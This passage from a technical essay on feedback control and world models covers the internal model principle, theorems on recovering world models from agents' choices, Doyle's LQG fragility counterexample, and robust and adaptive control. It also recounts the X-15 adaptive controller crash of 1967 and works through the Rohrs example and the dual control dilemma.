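The control loop from the earlier algebra shows why. Let the perception s be the sum of the output r and the disturbance d, with a reference of 0. To hold s at exactly 0, the output must equal −d at every moment. But the error is then also 0, so the controller must keep producing −d without any input. A controller whose output is a fixed multiple of the error can't do this, because its output is 0 whenever the error is 0.

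An integrator can do it when d is constant. Its output changes at a rate of k times the error and stays where it is when the error reaches 0. This qualifies Conant and Ashby's claim that error control always leaves some variation. For a sine wave, the controller needs a part that keeps swinging at the right frequency without being pushed, like a pendulum without friction. The simplest controller of this kind obeys

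r″ + ω₀² r = k × (rate of change of the error)

where r″ is the acceleration of the output and ω₀ is 2π times the frequency to which the designer has tuned the oscillator. Setting ω₀ to 0 turns it back into an integrator. Since r = s − d and the error is −s, substitution gives

s″ + k s′ + ω₀² s = d″ + ω₀² d

The right-hand side is 0 if d is a sine wave at exactly the tuned frequency, and the damping term k s′ then makes s die away. If the disturbance has a different frequency, with ω equal to 2π times that frequency, the right-hand side is (ω₀² − ω²) d. The loop then lets through this fraction of the disturbance for ever:

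|ω₀² − ω²| / √((ω₀² − ω²)² + k²ω²)

The table applies the formula to a disturbance of one cycle a second. It uses k = 8.64, the value that Bourbon and Powers fitted to a person tracking a target, and ignores reaction delay.

| Frequency of the oscillator (cycles a second) | Share of the disturbance left over |
|---|---|
| 0 (integrator) | 59% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0% |
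| 1.1 | 15% |
| 2 | 91% |

If the oscillator's frequency is wrong by 10 per cent, about a seventh of the disturbance remains, which is still much less than with an integrator. But if the oscillator runs at more than about 1.4 times the disturbance's frequency, the controller does worse than the integrator. It also does nothing about a constant disturbance, so an engineer who expects both constant and oscillating disturbances has to include both an integrator and an oscillator.

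The controller must contain the law by which the disturbance changes, but the designer doesn't have to know the size or timing of the wave, because the loop finds these from the error. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, define a model along these lines. Each state of the environment corresponds to a state of the controller, several environment states may share one controller state, and the correspondence still holds after both advance one step.

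Their review also shows how much the principle assumes. The environment must run by itself, unaffected by the controller, and the whole system must reach the target from any starting state and stay there. Baltieri and colleagues find one of the remaining assumptions hard to justify. The principle doesn't cover loops that may leave a small error, such as the high-gain loops that PCT describes. Even where the principle applies, the copy is of the disturbance and doesn't predict how the world will respond to the agent's actions, so it isn't a world model.

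### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind do concern such predictions. They start from assumptions about what an agent can achieve and show that its choices must then reveal how the world works.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as classifying an image, and must keep deciding well after changes to the process that generates its data. Its regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one. If the regret is small for a large enough family of changes, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model, a description of which variables influence others and how strongly. To recover this model, Richens and Everitt mix different changes in varying proportions and note the proportions at which the best decision switches.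 When the regret is small, the error in the model grows in proportion to it.

The theorem does not cover decisions that affect the environment, so it applies to none of the control loops described so far. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) credit Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending it to sequences of such decisions.

Richens and colleagues (2025) instead vary the goals within a single environment, where actions do have effects. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and its transition probabilities stay fixed. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent must achieve every goal of depth up to n with a probability at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. So δ is a kind of regret, which is 0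 for a perfect agent and 1 for one that may always fail.

To find the probability that an action in some state leads to a particular result, the researchers give the agent an either-or goal. The agent must return to that state and repeat the action, say, ten times. It can succeed by getting the result at most r times or by getting it more than r times, but it must commit to one of these, and its choice of action shows which. The researchers then raise r from 0 to 10 and watch for the value at which the agent switches from one option to the other.

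Suppose the true probability of the result is 0.7. With r = 6, the probability of getting the result at most six times is 0.35, so a perfect agent bets on more than six. With r = 7, the probability of getting it at most seven times is 0.62, so the agent switches to betting on at most seven. The researchers can infer from a switch at r = 7 that the true probability lies between about 0.64 and 0.74. With a hundred repetitions, the width of that range would shrink to about 0.01.

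Imperfect agents may switch at the wrong place, but not too far off if they are to meet their success rate. Writing P for the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate differs from it by no more than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, a perfect agent with goals of depth 51 gives an error of at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible (δ = 0.9) gives an error of up to 0.32 at that depth and up to 0.1 at a depth of 501. So even an agent that handles very long goals badly must have accurate knowledge. Rare events are an exception, because for P = 0.01 the perfect agent's bound at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore know almost nothing about them.

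At depth 1 the bound becomes useless, and Richens and colleagues prove that no better method exists for short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the result of the next action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, so it would choose the same action whether the chances were 90 and 20 per cent or 51 and 50. The researchers construct a short-sighted agent that is optimal whatever the value of the transition probability they want to find.

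Another reason the theorem does not apply to a thermostat is that the device has only one goal and nobody can offer it an alternative. Feedback works well for a thermostat but is less useful in the either-or task, because the agent must choose before it sees the results.

The conditions are strict, but an experiment suggests that the method can still work when agents fail at some goals. The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents could handle deeper goals.

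Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. The model's information is in the agent's choices taken together, and the researchers need an algorithm to extract it. In that respect they are like the observer who attributes beliefs to a thermostat. But an observer can attribute beliefs even to a doorstop, whereas the probabilities the researchers recover are those of the real environment, within a known error.

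### When nobody tells the agent which world it is in

The DeepMind theorems assume that the agent knows which change has occurred, or that there is only one environment. Yamin and colleagues drop that assumption. Their agent knows its goal, but must work out from its own experience which of several environments it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory contents in each when it reaches that state. If the memory is also enough to predict the value of certain simple test goals, one can decode from it roughly what each action will do next.

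The test used a small grid world in which a corridor leads to a fork, and the agent must reach the end of the upper or lower arm. In one version the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded in 19 per cent of trials, less than the 50 per cent it would have got by guessing and sticking to the guess. Agents with memory succeeded in 75 to 88 per cent. There were only eight training runs of each kind, so the differences among the agents with memory may be due to chance.

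When an agent first reached the fork, its memory held no sign of which version it was in, because nothing in the corridor differs between versions. After an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back, a simple classifier could identify the version from its memory at least 97 per cent of the time. This is a small-scale form of model repair, similar to what people do when a handle starts to work backwards. In both cases the agent has to retain only which way the control now works.

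### Which kind of model each result supports

The table sets out what "model" means in each argument and whether a simple on-off thermostat has one.

| Argument | What counts as a model | Does a thermostat have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Kennaway | Internal signals that relate to one another as things in the world do | No |
| His critics | Any correlation with the surroundings | Yes, and so does a thermometer |
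| Conant and Ashby | A mapping from the system's events to actions | Roughly, since the temperature mostly determines whether the heating is on |
| Virgo and colleagues | Beliefs that an observer can attribute consistently | Yes, and so does a doorstop |
| Internal model principle | A copy of the law that the disturbance follows | No, though an integrator has one for constant disturbances |
| Richens and colleagues | Transition probabilities that the agent's choices reveal | No, since it has a single goal |
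| Yamin and colleagues | Memory that differs between environments needing different actions | No |

The results that imply a thermostat has a model don't require it to predict anything, so they don't contradict PCT's claim that most behaviour needs no world model. That claim is harder to defend for an agent that must choose among many long courses of action before seeing how any of them turns out. Richens and colleagues give good reason to think such an agent has learned how its world responds, although an agent with a single fixed task may need only a model that gets the values of its options right.

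## An optimal controller that an error of one per cent can destabilise

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller is the classic design for combining feedback with a world model. It dates from around 1960, when engineers began using computers to find the best possible controllers. In the lecture slides *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström attribute its popularity partly to convenience. Once engineers have a model and have decided how much errors matter, the calculation is automatic, even with many sensors and actuators. Aircraft and spacecraft designers adopted it because they often had good models.

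A linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller uses a model with linear equations, a quadratic cost that adds up squared deviations from the target and squared commands, and the assumption that noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve. The controller combines an estimator, called a Kalman filter, with a feedback rule. The filter runs the model alongside the real system. It predicts how the state will change under the current command, compares the expected sensor reading with the actual one, and corrects its estimate in proportion to the difference. The feedback rule then calculates the next command from the estimate as if it were the true state. If the model is right, engineers can design the two parts separately and still get the lowest possible average cost.

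### Doyle's counterexample

By the mid-1970s, design studies for an F-8C aircraft and a Trident submarine had exposed weaknesses in LQG controllers. Engineers wanted to know how much model error such a controller was sure to tolerate, which they call its guaranteed margin. John Doyle, then working for Honeywell, answered in a two-page note, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978). Its full abstract, "There are none," meant that LQG controllers in general have no guaranteed margin.

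His example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, which the controller should keep at 0. A prime marks a rate of change, u is the command, y is the sensor reading, and w and v are noise:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v

The model assumes that m, the actuator's gain, is 1. Writing x̂₁ and x̂₂ for the estimates, the LQG controller is:

x̂₁′ = x̂₁ + x̂₂ + d (y − x̂₁)

x̂₂′ = x̂₂ + u + d (y − x̂₁)

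u = −f (x̂₁ + x̂₂)

The controller gain is f = 2 + √(4 + q), where q says how much deviations matter compared with effort. The estimator gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the strength of the noise w compared with the sensor noise. Doyle showed that the loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m) d f > 0

With q = σ = 60, both gains are 10, and the condition becomes m < 1.01. An actuator slightly more than 1 per cent stronger than the model assumes therefore destabilises the loop. The other stability conditions require m to be above about 0.93. At m = 1.02 the state's deviation doubles about every 16 units of time, whereas without control it would double in less than one unit.

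Higher gains make the loop more fragile. Stephen Tu's blog post *no gain margins lqg* (2017) gives an example with f = d = 10,000, in which increasing m by one part in a million destabilises the loop. Lower gains help only a little, because neither gain can fall below 4, and even then an increase in m of more than 6.25 per cent destabilises the loop.

### Why acting on the estimate is fragile

The same feedback rule is very robust if it uses the true state. With u = −f (x₁ + x₂) and f = 10, the loop is stable for every m above 0.2. Rules of this type, called linear-quadratic regulators, generally remain stable with any actuator gain from half the modelled value upwards, or with a lag of up to a sixth of a cycle.

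The estimator creates a second way for a command to affect later commands. If m = 1, a command moves the real system and the model equally, so it has no effect on the difference between them. Otherwise, every command adds an error of (m − 1)u to the estimate of x₂, and this error changes the next command.

Suppose m is exactly 1.01, there is no noise, and the state is x₁ = 1.01 and x₂ = −1.01. If the estimates are 1.00 and −1.10, the command is −10 × (−0.10) = 1. The actuator turns this into 1.01, which is exactly enough to hold x₂ still. The other rates of change are also 0, so the loop stays off target for ever. The sensor reading differs from the expected one by only 0.01, and the resulting correction keeps the estimates where they are. If m is any larger, the state drifts outwards. A rule that used the true state could not get stuck this way. It would calculate x₁ + x₂ = 0 and send no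 command, so x₂ would start to move and the rule would respond.

An agent that learns without a model can end up with the same weakness. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a discrete-time version of Doyle's system, where the LQG controller tolerates only a 0.07 per cent increase in actuator gain. Standard gradient-descent learning also produced controllers with poor margins. The fragile controller has the lowest cost, so an agent that only minimises cost has no reason to avoid it.

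### The small-gain theorem

Engineers can guarantee stability without knowing the model error exactly, as long as they know a limit on its size. The gain of a stable linear system G, written ‖G‖, is the largest factor by which it amplifies a sine wave of any frequency. The small-gain theorem says that a feedback loop made of two stable systems, T and Δ, is stable if

‖T‖ × ‖Δ‖ < 1

In words, if every signal comes back smaller after one trip round the loop, no signal can keep growing.

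To apply the theorem to Doyle's example, write the actuator's gain as 1 + Δ, so that Δ is the model error. T is then the rest of the loop, which determines how strongly the extra effect Δu changes later commands. With f = d = 10,

T(s) = 100 (2s − 1) / (s² + 8s + 1)²

where s stands for jω, j is the square root of −1, and ω is 2π times the frequency. T amplifies most at zero frequency, by a factor of 100, so the theorem guarantees stability for any Δ with a gain below 0.01. If the rule sees the true state, T(s) = 10s / (s² + 8s + 1). This amplifies by at most 1.25, so Δ can be anything below 0.8.

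The theorem can be stricter than necessary. In Doyle's loop it allows an error of only 1 per cent in either direction, although the loop would stay stable with an actuator 7 per cent weaker than modelled. But the theorem also covers errors that vary with frequency, including unmodelled dynamics (behaviour, often fast, that the model leaves out). For example, suppose the actuator takes 0.1 units of time to move 63 per cent of the way to a new command. The product of T and Δ then stays below 0.66 at every frequency, so the loop is stable. The lag hardly affects the slow signals that Doyle's loop amplifies a hundredfold.

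### What robust design costs

In robust design, the designer assumes a limit on the model error and looks for a controller that works for every system within that limit. One common method, H∞ control, minimises the largest amplification from disturbances to errors. When the model is right, a robust controller performs worse than one designed for that model alone.

Doyle's example shows how large the loss of performance can be. In the LQG design with f = d = 10, the estimator corrects both estimates with a gain of 10. The table shows the effect of raising only the gain that corrects x̂₂. The last column compares the average cost with that of the LQG controller when m really is 1.

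| Gain correcting x̂₂ | Values of m with a stable loop | Extra cost if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (LQG) | 0.93 to 1.01 | none |
| 11 | 0.90 to 1.02 | 4% |
| 15 | 0.80 to 1.06 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.71 to 1.11 | 79% |
| 40 | 0.51 to 1.31 | 297% |

Doubling the tolerated increase from 1 to 2 per cent raises the cost only slightly, but tolerating 31 per cent almost quadruples it. Adjusting other gains as well might achieve the same tolerance at a lower cost.

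The estimator in the last row is also the one that the LQG method produces if the designer pretends that all the noise, with a strength of 960, enters through x₂. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise to make the estimator more robust. In an undated letter to Doyle, the control engineer Sigurd Skogestad reports that adding an enormous amount of it to x₂ recovers almost all the margin of the rule that uses the true state. He also tried a PID controller, which adds three terms based on the error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. Tuned by his standard rules, it tolerated any actuator gain above a third of the modelled value.

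Skogestad wonders whether Doyle's problem gets little attention because it rarely occurs when engineers choose sensible settings. But he points out that most stability proofs for model predictive control assume that the controller measures the whole state, so they don't cover a controller that relies on an estimator.

### Controllers that see through a camera

Some tasks are fragile with any controller. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, tested this on a simulated cart that had to balance a one-metre pole for ten seconds. The researchers made the top part of the pole invisible and gave the controller only the position of the highest visible point. The position of a low point depends mostly on where the cart is and only a little on how far the pole is leaning.

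For any controller that keeps the pole up, theory says that the largest amplification of sensor noise is at least

|pq − 1| / |p − q|

Here p, about 1.066, is the factor by which a small lean grows in each time step without control. The number q depends on the height of the visible point. It is about 1.198 at 0.9 metres and gets closer to p as the point moves down, which raises the minimum amplification.

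Xu and colleagues compared a reinforcement learning agent, which received the last 200 readings, with an H∞ controller based on a linear model learned from data. The table gives the average time before failure, in seconds, both with exact readings and with readings that a neural network estimated from colour images. The network's typical error was only 0.25 per cent of the range.

| Visible height | Minimum noise amplification | Learning agent, exact | Learning agent, camera | H∞, exact | H∞, camera |
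|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 m | 2.1 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 m | 2.9 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 m | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At 0.8 metres, the small camera error cuts the learning agent's time from ten seconds to 2.5, in line with the theory. The theory doesn't directly explain why the agent also fails at 0.7 metres with exact readings, since there is no noise to amplify. Xu and colleagues suspect that learning is slow because only near-perfect policies earn useful rewards when the task is this hard. The H∞ controller did worse mainly because its linear model was accurate only near the vertical. It balanced the pole if the starting lean was small and otherwise failed almost at once. But it needed only a few hundred data points, while the learning agent trained for up to 10,000 attempts.

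Newer theory supports the link between fragile control and slow learning. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) prove a lower limit on how far any linear controller learned from a large set of recorded data falls short of the optimal one. In a system modelled on Doyle's, they set the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort to the same small number. Making that number 100 times smaller multiplies the data needed to keep the shortfall to a given size by about 1,000. A better sensor makes learning harder because it leads the optimal controller to react more aggressively, so small errors in the model matter more. Giving the learner a longer history of readings doesn't remove the limit. If the model has the wrong form, even unlimited data may leave an error that the controller is very sensitive to.

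Another approach is to treat errors in perception as a disturbance of limited size. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reduces each camera image to a few numbers and estimates how wrong these can be in each state. Its controller then plans a route that should stay safe for any error within those limits. In simulated trials with a car, it reached the goal safely 98.5 per cent of the time, against 93.5 per cent for a controller that did not allow for perception errors. In a task where sensing was accurate only in some areas, the figures were 100 and 90 per cent, and the VISION-SLS controller took a detour through an area with better sensing. The two controllers did equally well with a quadrotor and a humanoid robot. Even with the VISION-SLS controller, the car broke a safety constraint in 1.6 per cent of trials. The method's guarantee depends on the error limits, which the researchers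 estimated from samples in a way that allowed for some outliers.

Engineers can also check a controller after designing it. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates limits on how each pixel can change as objects move, and uses them to find an outer limit on the states the system can reach. The method has worked on simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

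### A force that neither agent has modelled

An LQG controller can also miss its target while remaining stable. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, simulated agents that had to bring a one-kilogram block to rest at position 0 on a frictionless surface, using noisy readings of its position and velocity. The LQG agents estimated both accurately and stopped the block at the target. When an outside force that was not in their model began to push the block, they slowed it but let it move away from the target, and their estimates became inaccurate.

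With the settings that Baltieri and Buckley used, the equations imply that a constant force of one newton leaves the block at rest about 5.9 metres from the target. The agent, however, estimates that the block is 4.9 metres away and moving back towards it at 1.3 metres per second. Because the block seems to be returning already, the agent pushes only hard enough to cancel the force.

The other agents used active inference, a theory in which an organism acts to make its sensations match its predictions. Their model was deliberately false, with an imaginary spring that pulled the block to the target and an imaginary damper that slowed it. Their estimates of position and velocity were very inaccurate even without the outside force, yet the agents brought the block to the target and kept it there when the force began.

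Baltieri and Buckley trace this success to integral action. The active-inference agent changes its push at a rate that depends on its prediction errors for position, velocity and acceleration. Over time, the position errors add up to an integral term, and the velocity and acceleration errors add up to terms in position and velocity, so the agent acts as a PID controller. By the internal model principle, a controller needs an integral term to cancel a constant force completely. The LQG agent has no integral term, because its push depends only on its current estimate.

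The comparison therefore shows the value of integral action more than the value of active inference, since engineers can add an integral term to an LQG controller too. They can also have the estimator estimate the unknown force. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) adds such an estimate to a linear-quadratic regulator for an aircraft, and calculates that the regulator keeps its guaranteed margins for errors in the actuators. Both remedies compensate for a force missing from the model but leave the modelled strength of the actuator unchanged. To correct the modelled strength while running, a controller has to adjust itself, as some flight controllers do.

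## Adaptive flight control and the risks of self-adjustment

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs. This is useful in aircraft because a control surface has less effect in thin air than in dense air. The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, was an extreme case. A B-52 bomber released it at 45,000 feet, and on its highest flight it reached 354,200 feet, where its tail surfaces had almost no effect. It was back in dense air minutes later, so in the algebra of the control loop, kf rose from about 0 to a large value during a single descent.

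On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains by hand. The third had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

### How the MH-96 set its gains

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the controller's design. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. The controller passed this command through a reference model, which specified how the aircraft should respond. In pitch (nose up or down), the model closed 63 per cent of the gap to a new command in half a second, and in roll it took a third of a second. The controller compared the model's output with the measured rate of rotation, multiplied the difference by a gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly.

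The MH-96 adjusted its gain without a world model or measurements of the air. It raised the gain until the loop that moved the tail surfaces was close to instability and began to oscillate slightly. A filter picked out oscillations at that loop's natural frequency. If they grew beyond a preset size, the controller lowered the gain; otherwise, it raised it. In denser air the oscillation starts at a lower gain, so this method roughly matched the gain to the conditions.

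The MH-96 worked well in many respects. On a simulator, it gave acceptable handling even when engineers changed the aircraft's aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly it without help. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system above the atmosphere and during re-entry, and rated the two about the same elsewhere.

The system was vulnerable because the gain depended on a single clue. Thompson and Welsh report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements all contained some of the frequency that the filter let through, so they often lowered the gain unnecessarily. Very large, slow signals overloaded the electronics and hid the oscillation, and the gain then rose too high.

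### The flight of 15 November 1967

Both errors occurred on the aircraft's last flight, which Major Michael Adams piloted. Barshi, Statler and Orr recount in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc and disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Managers had not required that the experiment be tested under flight conditions before it was installed.

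The electrical noise kept pushing the gains down. This would hardly have mattered in the atmosphere, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the X-15 steered with small rockets above the atmosphere, and the MH-96 switched them on when the average gain reached 90 per cent and off when it fell to 60 per cent. The rockets were therefore off for most of the time that Adams needed them, and no light or dial showed him that they were off.

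The aircraft began to drift off its heading. According to NASA's biographical page *Michael J. Adams*, it was pointing 15 degrees to the right by the time it reached its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. Adams then switched to manual control of the rockets. He had earlier put his main attitude display into a special mode for precise pointing, but he seems to have read it as if it were in its usual mode, so his corrections turned the aircraft further off its heading. Within about half a minute it was flying sideways, and it went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. The ground controllers had no display of its heading, and shortly before the spin they told Adams he was in "real good shape".

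The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and in a steep dive. According to NASA, Adams still had a good chance of landing. But during the spin, the fast rotation and his large commands had hidden the oscillation that normally lowered the gains, so all the gains had risen to their maximum. The pitch loop became unstable. The tail surfaces swung back and forth as fast as they could move, 26 degrees a second, and the gain stayed high while the air grew denser. Since the same surfaces controlled roll, Adams lost control of both pitch and roll. The aircraft broke up at about 60,000 feet, less than five minutes after launch, killing him.

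The X-15 crash had more causes than the "non-robust adaptive controller" blamed in a caption on Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight*. The accident board also named distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo, although Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the planned manoeuvres. They conclude that the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. They also say that Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and that doing so would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

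Thompson and Welsh add that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented it too. But they don't excuse the adaptive controller, because its purpose was to cope with such practical problems. They also doubt that the X-15 needed an adaptive controller, since the other two X-15s had flown satisfactorily at more than six times the speed of sound without one. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

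### Updating the gains from the tracking error

The MH-96 had a reference model, but it adjusted its gains based on the oscillation it detected. Model-reference adaptive control, the standard method in later theory, adjusts the gains directly from the difference between the real response and the reference model's response. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the accident in simulation and designed a replacement controller that they could prove stable under certain assumptions.

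Suppose the output y of a system responds to a command u from the controller like this:

y′ = −y + 2u

The designer wants it to respond to the pilot's command r three times as fast, and without overshooting. The reference model, with output yₘ, is therefore:

yₘ′ = −3yₘ + 3r

The controller uses two adjustable gains:

u = k₁ r − k₂ y

Substituting this into the first equation gives y′ = −(1 + 2k₂) y + 2k₁ r, which matches the reference model exactly if k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = 1. The controller doesn't know the numbers in the first equation, so it can't calculate these values. It uses the tracking error, e = y − yₘ, to adjust the gains:

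k₁′ = −γ e r

k₂′ = γ e y

The number γ sets the speed of adaptation. If r and y are positive and the output is too high, the law weakens the response to the command and strengthens the feedback that pulls the output down.

To see that the law works, let V be e²/2 plus 1/γ times the sum of the squared errors in the two gains. The equations above imply that V changes at a rate of −3e², so it never rises. The tracking error and the gains therefore stay bounded, and if the command is also bounded, the tracking error tends to zero.

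The proof does not establish whether the gains become correct. Suppose r is held at 1, the gains start at k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0, and γ is 0.01. The output starts at 2, while the reference model's output is 1. The error of 1 lowers k₁ by 0.01 a second and raises k₂ by 0.02 a second. After ten seconds the output is about 1.5, and after a minute about 1.09. It eventually settles at 1, but k₁ and k₂ settle at about 0.79 and 0.29 instead of their correct values, 1.5 and 1.

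Those gains would be right for a different system, y′ = −1.9y + 3.8u. In both that system and the real one, a constant u produces a constant output twice as large, so a constant command can't distinguish them. If the pilot now changes the command, the output will respond only about half as fast as the reference model until the gains adapt further.

### The Rohrs example

Proofs of this kind appeared for many adaptive controllers in the 1970s. They assumed that the designer knew the general form of the system, though not its numbers. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein challenged that assumption in papers published from 1982 onwards, including *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983). Their best-known example is the system above, with an actuator that takes a little time to respond:

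y = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229) × u

The first fraction is the system the designer knows about. The second is the unmodelled dynamics, which delay slow signals by about 0.13 seconds and leave their size unchanged. These dynamics do no harm with the ideal gains, and the loop stays stable until k₂ reaches 17.03. Without the actuator's lag, k₂ would have no upper limit.

A controller with fixed gains would therefore have plenty of margin, but an adaptive controller can use it up, for example under a constant disturbance. Suppose the pilot commands 0 and the sensor reads too high by d. The reference model's output is 0, so the whole sensor reading counts as tracking error. The law then raises k₂ at a rate of γ times the reading squared. Feedback reduces the reading to d/(1 + 2k₂) but never to 0, so k₂ keeps rising. The table shows this for γ = 1, d = 0.5 and k₂ starting at its ideal value.

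| Time | k₂ | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 1 minute | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| 10 minutes | 4.4 | 0.05 |
| 1 hour | 8.3 | 0.03 |
| 8 hours | 17.0 | 0.01 |

In this failure, called parameter drift, the measured error keeps shrinking for eight hours before the loop becomes unstable, so someone who watched only the tracking error would think the controller was improving. A vibration can have the same effect much faster. If the sensor error is a sine wave of size 0.5 at 16.1 radians a second (about 2.6 cycles a second), the same law takes k₂ to its limit in about 40 seconds.

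A high-frequency command can also destabilise the loop, even with a perfect sensor. Rohrs and colleagues used a command that combined a constant and a sine wave at 16.1 radians a second. At that frequency, the reference model's output trails the command by a little less than a quarter of a cycle. Because of the actuator, the real output trails it by half a cycle, so it falls when the command rises. The update law responds to this mismatch by raising k₁, as it would if k₁ were too low. That makes the response to the constant part of the command too strong, which raises k₂. Both gains keep climbing because no values could remove the mismatch.

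The original proof rules this out by assuming the loop never lags by more than a quarter of a cycle. With the actuator included and the gains at their ideal values, the lag exceeds a quarter of a cycle at frequencies above about 4.7 radians a second.

In both cases this happens because the law multiplies two signals and adds up the product over time. If both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product usually has a constant part, so the total grows without limit. Rohrs and colleagues found the same structure in all the algorithms they studied and concluded that engineers could not use them "with confidence in practical designs". When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published a version in a leading control journal, the editor added a commentary by Karl Åström because the claim was controversial.

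### Remedies and their costs

Engineers continued to work on adaptive control after the Rohrs example. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists various modifications and, later, wide use in industry. Each of the usual remedies requires the designer to give something up or to know something more.

Persistent excitation means keeping the command varied enough to identify every gain. A constant command fixes only one relation between k₁ and k₂, but a sine wave reveals both the size and the delay of the response, which is enough to determine the two gains. If k₂ drifts upwards, the output stops following the changing command properly, and the resulting error pushes k₂ back. The drawback is that the aircraft must keep moving when the pilot would rather hold it steady. The command must also vary slowly enough for the model to be roughly right, and the sine wave at 16.1 radians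 a second was too fast for that.

A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the measured error is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the constant sensor error in the table would never have changed k₂, because the measured error began at 0.17. Even if the sensor error were 2, k₂ would stop at 4.5. But the controller no longer corrects real errors below the threshold, and the designer must know roughly how large the disturbances will be. The vibration of size 0.5 would still destabilise the loop, because the measured error it causes grows as k₂ rises.

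Leakage continually pulls the gains back towards a chosen value. Adding −0.01k₂ to the update law makes k₂ settle at about 1.5 in the example with the constant disturbance. But the pull also acts when nothing is wrong. If both gains leak towards 0 and the aircraft flies steadily at zero command for 100 seconds, they fall to 37 per cent of their ideal values. Until the controller adapted again, the next constant command would produce only about 64 per cent of the intended output. Pulling the gains towards a good estimate instead of 0 reduces this problem, but the designer must have one.

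The designer can also set bounds on the gains. A limit of 5 on k₂ would keep it well away from 17. But to choose the limit, the designer needs to know which gains might be required and which would be dangerous, and the dangerous ones depend on dynamics that the model leaves out. Bounds alone also don't guarantee stability, because a loop can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable as the settings change. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a smooth version of such bounds does protect against unmodelled dynamics, provided that the system is linear and the controller can measure its whole state.

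Slower adaptation only delays the problem. Reducing γ from 1 to 0.01 increases the eight hours in the table to 800, and the 40 seconds for the vibration to just over an hour. That may be long enough for a ten-minute flight. But with γ = 0.01, the earlier example took about a minute to bring the output within 10 per cent of the command, which is too slow for an aircraft falling back into the atmosphere.

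### The dilemma of dual control

Persistent excitation conflicts with the goal of holding a system steady. When a controller keeps a variable constant, it learns very little about how that variable responds, and its model can become wrong without producing any control error. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this problem dual control in 1960, because every action both steers the system and provides information about it.

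Suppose a variable is 1 unit away from its target. An output of size u will move it by u, but the controller doesn't know in which direction, and gives each an equal chance. The expected squared error after the next step is then

½(1 + u)² + ½(1 − u)² = 1 + u²

A controller that considers only the next step chooses u = 0. It learns nothing, so it repeats this choice at every later step and the error remains. A test output of 0.1 raises the expected squared error from 1 to 1.01, but it reveals the direction, so the controller can remove the whole error at the following step. Over two steps, the total expected squared error is 1.01 instead of 2.

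With a noisy sensor, a movement of 0.1 might be too small to detect, and a larger test would disturb the system more. To find the best compromise, the controller has to plan for every way its estimates might change as well as everything the system might do. This calculation quickly becomes too large for realistic systems, so engineers usually add small test signals instead, and reinforcement learning researchers use exploration bonuses for a similar purpose.

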